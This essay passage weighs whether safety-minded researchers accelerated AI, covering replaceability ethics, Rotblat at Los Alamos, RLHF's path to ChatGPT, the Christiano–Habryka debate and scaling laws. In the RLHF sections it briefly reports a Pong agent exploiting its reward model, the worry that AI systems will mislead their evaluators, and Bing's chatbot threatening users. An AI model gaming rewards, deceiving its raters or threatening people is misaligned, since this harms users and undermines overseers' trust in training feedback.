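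A situation like the one in the last row is most likely when companies are growing quickly and good engineers are scarce. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd helped to found, came to think it had overstated the importance of replaceability. Its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* says that people with a good personal fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable, and suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. The organisation was warning people not to assume they would do little good, but the same warning applies to people who assume they would do little harm.

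The excuse works only if Ana's care makes the company safer and her engineering skill doesn't make it move faster than it would have without her.

### Doing harm and joining in

Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose a careful developer would cause 6 units of harm by taking part, and a rival would certainly cause 10 if the careful developer stayed out. A developer who only adds up harm will take part, but one who counts harm they do twice as much as harm they allow will compare 12 with 10 and refuse. With these numbers, any weight above about 1.7 leads to refusal.

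Williams thought the distinction between doing and allowing mattered but was too unclear to settle hard cases. Glover doubted that a deliberate act is any worse than a deliberate omission with equally foreseeable results. MacAskill gives some weight to a related asymmetry between causing harm and producing an equal benefit. He says it doesn't seem right to bomb a factory to save 101 people if doing so kills 100 other civilians as a side effect. But he thinks the objection from harm disappears if nobody ends up worse off.

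AI might meet that condition better than most dangerous work, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have the same victims whoever caused it. If a careful developer reduces that risk, it does so for everyone. But if the developer also brings the catastrophe forward by ten years, it harms old people who would otherwise have lived out their lives before it happened.

*Complicity* is responsibility for helping other people to do wrong. A getaway driver can't escape blame by proving that another driver was available, because he still took part in the robbery. An engineer who never decides whether to release a model may be in a similar position. But engineers are complicit only if their company is wrong to build frontier models. If it is, they can't defend themselves by saying they were easy to replace.

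Schindler's case complicates this. He joined a monstrous enterprise, but people admire him because he used his position to frustrate its purpose. Someone who joins an AI company to restrain it can make a similar defense, as long as they do restrain it.

A middle view is that acting in place of somebody worse can be permissible but is still objectionable. Those who take the job then have extra duties to say openly that the work would normally be wrong, press for rules that would stop everyone from doing it, and help compensate the people it harms. Nate Soares likewise wants Anthropic to do more to make its own work unnecessary.

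### If everyone reasoned this way

A common test of an excuse is to ask what would happen if everyone used it. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But suppose scientists took such jobs only when somebody equally qualified would otherwise have taken them. The same number of people would then work on the weapons, so everyone using the excuse would make no more difference than one person using it.

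The defence that someone else would do the work holds only if that is true. It is true of an engineer who fills a vacancy in a field with a fixed number of jobs, but not of founders, because the number of developers grows if every group that thinks itself more careful than the rest starts a company. People who add to the field rather than replace somebody therefore need a different argument.

Even developers who use the excuse honestly can produce an outcome none of them wants. Imagine two companies that would each stop if the other did. Each can truthfully say that its rival will carry on, and neither would achieve much by stopping alone. Glover made the same point about a state that disarms because it would be good if every state did, and is then destroyed by one that kept its weapons. The excuse may cover continuing, but it doesn't cover failing to propose that both companies stop. One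 way to make that offer would be Geoffrey Irving's suggestion that a company pause, then resume if nobody follows.

The excuse also depends on people judging their own care accurately. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at most one can be right, so an outsider who knows nothing else about them should give each, on average, at most a one-in-five chance of being right. All five will have reasons for thinking they are the exception.

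People also divide credit and blame in their own favour. A critic of MacAskill wrote on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre that someone who earns money in a harmful industry and gives it away can feel wholly responsible for the good, while sharing responsibility for the harm with everyone else in the industry. Similarly, a safety researcher may take personal credit for a new safeguard but regard the AI race as everyone's fault.

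MacAskill also worries that colleagues with different values could corrupt an idealistic recruit. He suggests declaring one's intentions publicly, so that going back on them would be embarrassing, or even signing a legally binding deed to give. This works well for donations, because anyone can check whether the money arrived. A promise to be careful is much harder to check unless it says exactly what the person or company will do.

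Glover accepted that most people lean towards their own interests and don't reason very subtly about consequences. So he concluded that when the excuse is valid, it may sometimes be better not to say so in print, and joked that he was hiding this conclusion at the end of his essay. AI companies have used the excuse publicly. Anthropic publishes its version of the excuse in the document it uses to train Claude, so a less careful company can use it too.

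### Rotblat and the German bomb

In a real race, the facts that justify taking part can change. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American atomic bomb laboratory, early in 1944. Like many others, he went because he feared that the Nazis would get a bomb first. *Scientists and War* (Crowley, 2004) reports that the same fear made the Allies willing to build one.

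Rotblat soon saw how enormous the American effort was and doubted that Germany could match it. In an interview quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he said that from then on his being there "was not really justified", but that he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. In March 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He stayed for another eight or nine months and resigned when he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before.

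Most of his colleagues carried on. The CERN Courier finds it remarkable how few people in the laboratory questioned this, since Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that the Germans would not get a bomb, but they seem to have made no great effort to alert the Americans. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States used the bombs on Japan. Crowley records that the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that year of an obligation to use the weapons to save American lives. Most physicists had joined the project for a different reason.

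Rotblat's departure was less simple than the legend. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British pushed him out because they were in a dispute with the Americans over French scientists and wanted to remove everyone who wasn't British from their team. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in occupied Poland. For some years after the war, he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

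So Rotblat is a doubtful example of pure conscience, but still a good example of how a justification can lapse. He could name the belief that justified his work, and he accepted that the justification had gone when the belief turned out to be false. Even he took most of a year to leave. The scientists also had trouble finding out whether their justification still held. The historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, wrote that Groves tried to limit the news about Germany to keep them working. People who join an AI company because of what its rivals might do are in a similar position if they rely on the company to tell them how far along those rivals are.

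The physicists had one main rival, and its defeat was public. In AI, a new rival can replace one that people no longer fear. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build advanced AI first, Anthropic's founders distrusted Altman, and Amodei now points to authoritarian states. Each fear may be reasonable, but if the justification can shift from one rival to the next, it may never expire. Someone who takes a job for this reason would be wise to write down beforehand what would make them leave.

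### If the facts are as people claim

Suppose somebody worse would otherwise do the same work at the same time, and my taking the job keeps that person out of the field altogether. Then the objections about acceleration, new companies and displaced workers no longer apply. Neither does the objection about self-serving bias, because it was a reason to doubt what we are now supposing. If there are no other bad side effects, Glover would say the excuse succeeds.

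The objections from doing harm, complicity and integrity do not depend on those facts, but none of them shows that everyone should refuse. Most people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it will still do harm if the alternative is bad enough, as Williams thought Jim probably should. Complicity depends on whether the company itself is doing wrong, which is in dispute.

Integrity depends on what a person is committed to. MacAskill is willing to grant that Williams was right about George, but points out that many people have no such commitment, or have one that rests on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to fund Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving. Someone whose deepest commitment is to prevent an AI catastrophe may be able to work at Anthropic without betraying that commitment, if the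 work really makes a catastrophe less likely. Someone who has built their life around not making the kind of AI systems Anthropic makes can't work there without betraying theirs, and these objections give that person good grounds to refuse even when refusing prevents nothing. But the objections don't prove that a colleague who accepts is acting wrongly.

The excuse that someone else would do it applies to few founders or leading researchers. It best fits an ordinary engineer filling an ordinary vacancy, who is also the least able to make the company safer.

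## How reinforcement learning from human feedback reached ChatGPT

Critics who say safety research has sped up AI usually start with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers worried about catastrophe developed it, and less than six years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. People have also debated replaceability in more detail for RLHF than for any other case in AI, because one of the technique's developers and one of his critics both estimated how much it sped up AI.

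### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and a system trained on a clumsy formula may score highly without doing what its designers wanted. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down exactly. RLHF therefore has people judge:

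1. The model produces two or more outputs, and a person says which is better.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to give each output a score that predicts what people will prefer.
3. The main model practises on new tasks, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The scores become predictions through a formula much like the one behind chess ratings:

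Chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises it to 73 percent, and a two-point lead to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model then scores the main model's outputs, so people need to judge only a small sample of them. The weakness is that the main model learns to get high scores from the reward model, which only approximates what people want.

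### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) showed that the method could work with a practical amount of human feedback. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote it with Jan Leike and Shane Legg, then at DeepMind, and other colleagues. They presented the work partly as a response to the fear that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from ours.

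Christiano had a more specific motive. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate its actions and train it to favour those they rated highly. He expected this to run into serious trouble once AI systems could mislead their evaluators. But most researchers he talked to thought that training on human judgement was too expensive to be practical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. He wanted to deal with the expense so that people would work on the failures.

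In the experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. The most famous result was a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. A day's training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the minimum wage.

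The paper also recorded an early case of a system exploiting its reward model. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

Other people had thought of learning from human preferences before Christiano and colleagues, who acknowledged that they followed the same approach as work from 2012. RLHF Book starts its history in 2008 with a system called TAMER. Christiano and colleagues claimed credit for making the idea work with modern deep learning on much more complex behaviour. Earlier researchers had not made it practical for the kind of system that companies would later sell.

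### From summaries to InstructGPT

Christiano wanted to use the method on language models next, but an early attempt in 2017 was disappointing. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, was even more enthusiastic about language models than Christiano and hoped to go beyond RLHF to debate between AI systems. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and improved the method on summaries until it seemed ready for use in products, and some of the team then began to apply it to them. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and was replaced by Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind.

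InstructGPT was the product version. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so a user who asked a question might get more questions back. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to correct this. In the first stage, called *supervised fine-tuning*, the contractors wrote good answers and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, and used that model to train GPT-3 further by reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts.

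In 85 percent of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it gave about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, though it was no less biased. The supervised and reinforcement-learning runs for the largest model together used less than 2 percent of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3.

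The results are good evidence that work on RLHF contributed to AI capabilities, if capability includes usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and that, for OpenAI's customers at least, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They considered this good news for safety, because companies might refuse to use an alignment method that made their models worse. Researchers call such a loss in performance an "alignment tax", and RLHF's was low. InstructGPT scored somewhat worse on standard language tests, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

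The InstructGPT paper also admitted that following instructions better makes a model easier to misuse. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the researchers were in practice training the model towards what customers found valuable, much as an ordinary product team would.

### ChatGPT

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how it grew out of this work. OpenAI finished training an improved model, GPT-3.5, at the beginning of 2022, and Schulman's team built a conversational assistant on top of it. Google already had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman saw them as suited more to fun, such as playing a character, than to work such as editing code. The chat format improved the human feedback, because contractors had found it hard to say what made a good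 completion of a text but had a good intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave.

OpenAI did not expect much from the result. Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff had tested the chatbot and liked it, but nobody raved. The company had already trained the much stronger GPT-4, so its staff weren't excited either. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and said they could not recall a consumer internet product growing faster.

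Prakash (2023) wrote in Fortune that the launch "kicked off an artificial intelligence arms race". Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, planned to put the technology into its search engine, Bing, and Google rushed to release its own chatbot. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, Google's managers declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams onto AI.

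### Christiano and Habryka

About two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, and the two exchanged several replies.

Christiano argued that researchers can't get far with hard alignment problems until somebody has tried the basic solution. If they fear that an AI will learn to deceive the people who rate it, they can find out more from a system that people actually rate than from arguing about an imaginary one. Debate and several other proposals use the same machinery, since they also train a model on expensive human judgements. Some critics thought RLHF only covered up problems that would otherwise have forced companies to look for deeper solutions. Christiano replied that companies would have covered them up anyway, either with RLHF a bit later or with cruder tricks.

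He also thought someone was bound to develop RLHF. It was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", he wrote, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, but more people would have an obvious reason to develop it as models became more valuable. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, perhaps bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. This guess covers only Christiano's own contribution, including his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF.

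Habryka said he was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT, which in his view differed little from GPT-3 except for RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion into AI by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. He didn't think other people would have done the same work soon, since GPT-3 had been out for well over a year and Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company with its own RLHF system. He thought Anthropic hardly counted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also remembered that people who defended RLHF research in earlier conversations had said it might well not happen without them.

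Another commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, they would have delivered its safety benefits too, which weakens Christiano's case. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped without his team, and that most research mainly makes things happen sooner. His team had developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, so safety researchers could start early on what came next.

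This is a fair answer if they used the head start well. Christiano admitted they got less from it than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models roughly a hundred times smaller than those methods turned out to need. The objection he found most compelling was that he could have left RLHF to others and worked on something better suited to small models. He also thought critics had a stronger case against safety-minded people for helping to train language models at all.

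### Whether imitation would have been enough

Much of the disagreement is about how good ChatGPT would have been without reinforcement learning. Christiano listed other reasons for its success: it was free and easy to use, its underlying model was better than GPT-3, and the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to reinforcement learning.

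He based this partly on two OpenAI models of 2022. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, and used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. However, text-davinci-002 had learned partly from its own outputs that people had rated highly, so it too depended on human feedback. If RLHF includes that kind of training, the comparison is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have achieved without RLHF.

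InstructGPT offers a cleaner comparison, which is less favourable to Christiano. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the full version to one trained only with supervised fine-tuning about 73 percent of the time. This figure doesn't measure how much better the answers were, because a small but consistent improvement could produce it too.

Another commenter suggested that it might be better to compare the worst answers than the average ones. Reinforcement learning may improve good answers only a little but prevent many terrible ones, and a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries mostly about the terrible ones. Pichai's later account of Google's delay fits this. NDTV reported that he said in October 2025 that Google's own chatbot had still had "a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared, and that people would not have accepted it from Google.

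Schulman is the person best placed to judge. Patel asked him, in effect, whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for supervised fine-tuning. Schulman thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. With several rounds, in which people edited the model's answers and it learned from the edits, he thought outsiders "could have gotten pretty close", though it would have taken real work. So Christiano was probably right that reinforcement learning was not essential, but simple imitation was a poorer substitute than he implied. The better substitute relied on people repeatedly correcting the model's answers, which Schulman said "looks a bit more like RL".

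### Bing's chatbot as a natural experiment

In February 2023 Microsoft seemed to have accidentally run the missing experiment by releasing a chatbot trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sydney, its Bing chatbot, insulted and threatened users, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. A pseudonymous commentator guessed that Microsoft, hurrying to beat Google, had taken an early version of GPT-4 and given it only supervised fine-tuning. Habryka argued that this was evidence against Christiano, because the chatbot had been trained with the next best method and was "economically unviable".

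Microsoft later confirmed that Bing used GPT-4. The claim about its training was an inference from several clues:

- Bing repeated itself and drifted further off course as conversations went on, which is typical of models that have only learned to imitate.
- Microsoft had little time to build an RLHF system after ChatGPT appeared.
- A Microsoft manager who described the safety work in detail talked about fine-tuning and filters and did not mention reinforcement learning.
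- The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the model without more training.

The guess may well be right, but none of these clues proves it. "More training" could mean many things, and companies often leave out technical details.

Even if Microsoft did skip RLHF, Bing and ChatGPT differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate its effect. They used different models. Bing also searched the web, so users could influence it through what they posted, and it could read news stories about its own bad behaviour. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior manager on the product, blamed some of the worst conversations on a fault that made the model mix up who had said what and continue the user's side of a quarrel. Another commenter noted that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not repeat themselves as Bing did, although neither had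 used reinforcement learning. That suggests Microsoft had done supervised fine-tuning badly, so Bing is weak evidence of how well a careful company could have done it.

Evan Hubinger raised a rival explanation in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. His "scary hypothesis" was that such failures are harder to remove from larger, more capable models. If so, the same training might have worked better on a model less capable than Bing's.

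Habryka made the testable prediction that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Bing. On 1 March Parakhin wrote that Bing's new modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" and different prompts. This counts somewhat in Habryka's favour, although the limits on conversation length had come first and Parakhin did not say which change helped most. But "economically unviable" was too strong, since Microsoft kept the chatbot running throughout.

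### Who else adopted it

Before ChatGPT, RLHF had spread mainly through the people who developed it. Amodei and Tom Brown, another author of the 2017 paper, took it to Anthropic. Half of that paper's authors were from DeepMind, which later hired Irving and in September 2022 described Sparrow, a research chatbot trained with RLHF. Habryka overlooked Sparrow, but Sparrow is little evidence that outsiders would have developed the method by themselves.

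Companies without the original RLHF staff also released chatbots trained with the method soon after ChatGPT. The Chinese company Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and named RLHF among the methods behind it. In July, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, Meta published Llama 2, a family of models that anyone could download, and described in detail how it had trained the chat versions with RLHF.

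The speed of this adoption supports Christiano's view that companies would do RLHF once it mattered to them. But ChatGPT made it matter, and OpenAI had already published the method. Baidu and Meta showed that a competent company could copy RLHF within months, but not how long they would have taken to develop it if Christiano's team had done something else. Even Conjecture accepted that "something as low hanging as RLHF" might have come along eventually.

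Christiano named Schulman as someone who would have done it. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3, and liked to make useful things. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Schulman told Manke that, around the time OpenAI finished training GPT-3, he "decided to jump on the bandwagon" after colleagues had used language models for summaries. That summary work was part of the RLHF project, which makes Schulman a less independent replacement than Christiano needs, though it doesn't settle whether he could have been persuaded to stay away.

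Christiano also predicted that RLHF would become more important, and he seems to have been right. In 2024 Schulman agreed with Patel that GPT-4 had gained about 100 points on a chess-style rating since its release, and said most of the gain came from *post-training*, the stage that includes RLHF. A 100-point gap means people prefer the newer version about 64 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning later became central to reasoning models too, though much of that training rewards answers a computer can check.

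### Ten billion dollars in weeks

Christiano at first thought $10 billion was far too much to attribute to one product. He doubted that ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that amount, and complained that if Habryka attributed such large effects to every important event in AI, they would add up to many times the actual variation in investment. Habryka explained that he meant investment in the whole industry, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By these estimates, $50–125 billion depended on products, and ChatGPT had to account for only 8 to 20 percent of that to reach $10 billion.

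Christiano then said he was probably happy to agree. As a share of Habryka's total, $10 billion is small:

$10 billion / $500 billion = 2 percent

$10 billion / $200 billion = 5 percent

He also corrected his own objection, since variances have to add up, not effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

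If AI investment doubles every year, a 2 percent increase puts it a week and a half ahead of schedule, and a 5 percent increase puts it almost four weeks ahead. AI progress depends on more than money, so the effect on progress should be smaller. Christiano estimated that effect at one or two weeks if the increase lasted, and less than one week if it lasted a single year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

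Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought that money attracted by ChatGPT was more likely than other AI spending to go towards human-level AI, and counted each dollar as three to five times as harmful. That multiplier alone would raise Christiano's estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

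| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | Probably accepts $10 billion, if "AI investment" is very broad | $10 billion |
| Harm per dollar, compared with other AI spending | No adjustment given | 3–5 times as much |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Modest | At least half |
| How much sooner advanced AI comes because of the release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

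The critic's range and Christiano's are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Even the critic thought ChatGPT had shortened AI timelines by only two to four months. If RLHF accounted for half of that, its share is four to eight weeks. If it accounted for a tenth of Christiano's figure, its share is about one to three days. These shares cover the work of everyone who worked on RLHF, so they aren't directly comparable with Christiano's guess of a few days for himself.

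All these numbers are uncertain, and total investment is among the least certain. One commenter thought the major companies could not have spent close to $200 billion on AI in 2023, because they couldn't have hired people fast enough, and suggested about $50 billion. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 20 percent and, again assuming that investment doubles every year, bring investment forward by almost fourteen weeks. The $10 billion was also a guess, and when the UBS figures came out, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent.

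The dates of other releases offer a rough check that doesn't depend on dollar figures. Christiano expected that people would have realised how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out, which was fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Pichai said that without ChatGPT Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line", though he had an obvious reason to say that Google was close behind. If either launch would have had the same effect, ChatGPT started the rush about fifteen weeks early. Not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by less than that, since chips and training take time. This fits the lower part of Habryka's range or the upper part of Christiano's. The check covers only the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4.

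Habryka worried more about who had joined the race than about the weeks themselves. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and expected regulation to be much harder with both fully committed. Another commenter thought the shock might make the public and even the big companies more willing to accept regulation. Christiano also thought an earlier awakening could be good, though he found it reasonable to call the release a "really destructive decision by OpenAI".

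The few weeks lost have to be weighed against what the world gained from RLHF. The 2023 estimate of capabilities externalities assumed that a month of lost time does ten times as much harm as a month of extra safety progress does good. On that assumption, RLHF would have to advance the whole of safety research by about six weeks to make up for four lost days, or by more than a year to make up for eight lost weeks.

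## Scaling laws, GPT-3 and other ideas that spread

Paul Christiano thought that critics who blamed RLHF for speeding up AI would have a stronger case against the people worried about safety who had helped to train language models. RLHF makes a capable model easier to use, but somebody has to build the model first. Most of Anthropic's future founders were among the people building such models at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020.

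OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" presented evidence that language models improve predictably as they grow. OpenAI then released GPT-3, which was large enough for other companies to see how valuable that improvement was.

### What the scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from the web. They found that, given plenty of text, the loss depends on the number of parameters, N, through a simple formula called a power law:

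Loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Suppose a model has a loss of 3, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 20. Doubling its parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The loss falls to 2.85, and the typical probability rises to about 1 in 17. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and for computing power. The network's shape, such as its depth compared with its width, hardly mattered.

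These are poor returns. By the same formulas, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or a million times as much computing power. But they are predictable, which helps anyone deciding whether to pay for an enormous training run. A company can train some small models, extend the line and see roughly what loss a much larger model will reach. OpenAI later did this for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

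The laws do not predict which new abilities a model with a lower loss will have, and Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats such a law as a local empirical model, because different experiments give different slopes. One of Kaplan and colleagues' main recommendations, to spend most extra computing power on larger models and little of it on more text, also turned out to be wrong. In 2022 DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, estimates that following DeepMind's rule makes it about three times cheaper to match GPT-3. So for two years, Kaplan and colleagues' paper encouraged companies to train bigger models but led them to waste some of the money they spent.

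### Why OpenAI's safety team built larger models

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Older language models usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often do a new task when given only an instruction and a few examples in the prompt, and tests across 42 benchmarks showed that this ability grew with model size.

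The scaling-laws paper had ten authors, four of whom later co-founded Anthropic: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. All four also worked on GPT-3, as did two other Anthropic co-founders, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark.

Neither paper presents the work as safety research. Kaplan and colleagues wrote about their scaling laws as physicists might, comparing them to the ideal gas law. Brown and colleagues wanted to remove the need to collect data for every task and to test whether learning from a few examples would improve with scale. They discussed misuse and bias as consequences of the model, not as reasons to build it.

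The researchers gave their safety reasons elsewhere. In 2019 Amodei told Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model that was strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values" and that people could correct with feedback. Years later, in a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, Amodei said the "whole reason" for scaling the models up was that smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. A colleague added that the safety team had also done the scaling work to forecast AI. The team's members hoped good forecasts would make people take them and safety seriously.

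The 2019 interview shows that the founders were already giving the RLHF explanation before the boom. That explanation is a good reason to train a model that can hold a conversation, but a much weaker reason to publish the recipe, since OpenAI's safety team could have studied GPT-3 whether or not Google knew how it worked. Under the forecasting explanation, researchers did have to tell people what they found, but a forecast that persuades policymakers to worry about powerful AI can also persuade executives to buy the chips for it.

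### How rivals reacted

According to Hao, Google's researchers were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the transformer, a network design that Google had invented. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, had proposed building one giant model, but Google's leaders rejected the plan until ChatGPT came out. DeepMind gave language models more resources after GPT-3. Meta's researchers asked for more resources too but were refused, so they gathered computing power on their own initiative. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu became more interested in large models but kept their other AI projects going.

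ChatGPT led companies and investors to put more money into AI. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Mark Zuckerberg fully committed Meta to the technology, and Chinese investors began paying for enormous models. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion for such a project before anyone knew what the product would look like. Hao concluded that nobody else in Silicon Valley would have done so either. OpenAI had billionaire founders, an unusual ideology and, in Sam Altman, an exceptional fundraiser.

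Remmelt Ellen infers that if safety-minded people had held back, nobody else would have scaled language models nearly so soon. Hao's account supports this for the largest sums of money. It is less convincing about the models, because several companies built very large ones before ChatGPT. The Chinese companies Baidu and Inspur each trained a model larger than GPT-3 in 2021. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Google's leaders may have refused Dean's plan, but the company had approved this very expensive model at least seven months before ChatGPT was released.

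All of these models came after GPT-3, however, so they show how quickly others could follow, not whether others would have built such a model first. Cottier's study is more useful here because it examines what had held them back. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, only seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to replicate GPT-3 openly. Smaller groups lacked computing power and experienced engineers, but Google and DeepMind already had both. Rethink Priorities puts the cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million, which Google could easily have afforded. The two laboratories seem not to have known how useful such models were or how predictable the gains from scale were.

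If a lack of knowledge was holding other developers back, OpenAI's publications removed that obstacle for everyone, which makes them hard to defend as harmless. The study ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software. Most of that publicity came after OpenAI began selling access and users posted their experiments on Twitter. The GPT-3 paper had attracted much less attention. OpenAI's staff had delayed it by about four months, partly to keep a powerful model from spreading, but selling access undid much of the effect of that delay.

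### Who else could have done it

Baidu's researchers had found the same kind of regularity more than two years before OpenAI. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports tests on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition that used about 50 years of processor time. In each, error fell as a power law as training data grew. For models that predict words, doubling the data cut the loss by about 4 percent. Better network designs lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as data increased. Hestness and colleagues also pointed out that a company could use these power laws to work out how much computing power it would need for a given accuracy.

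Kaplan and colleagues called this work perhaps the closest to their own. They also cited a very recent study that had fitted a similar formula to model size and data together. That study was part of the research behind *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Jonathan Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis. So at least two other groups were already working on scaling laws. If OpenAI had kept its paper private, researchers would probably have had something similar fairly soon, though perhaps without the experiments on computing power that supported spending more.

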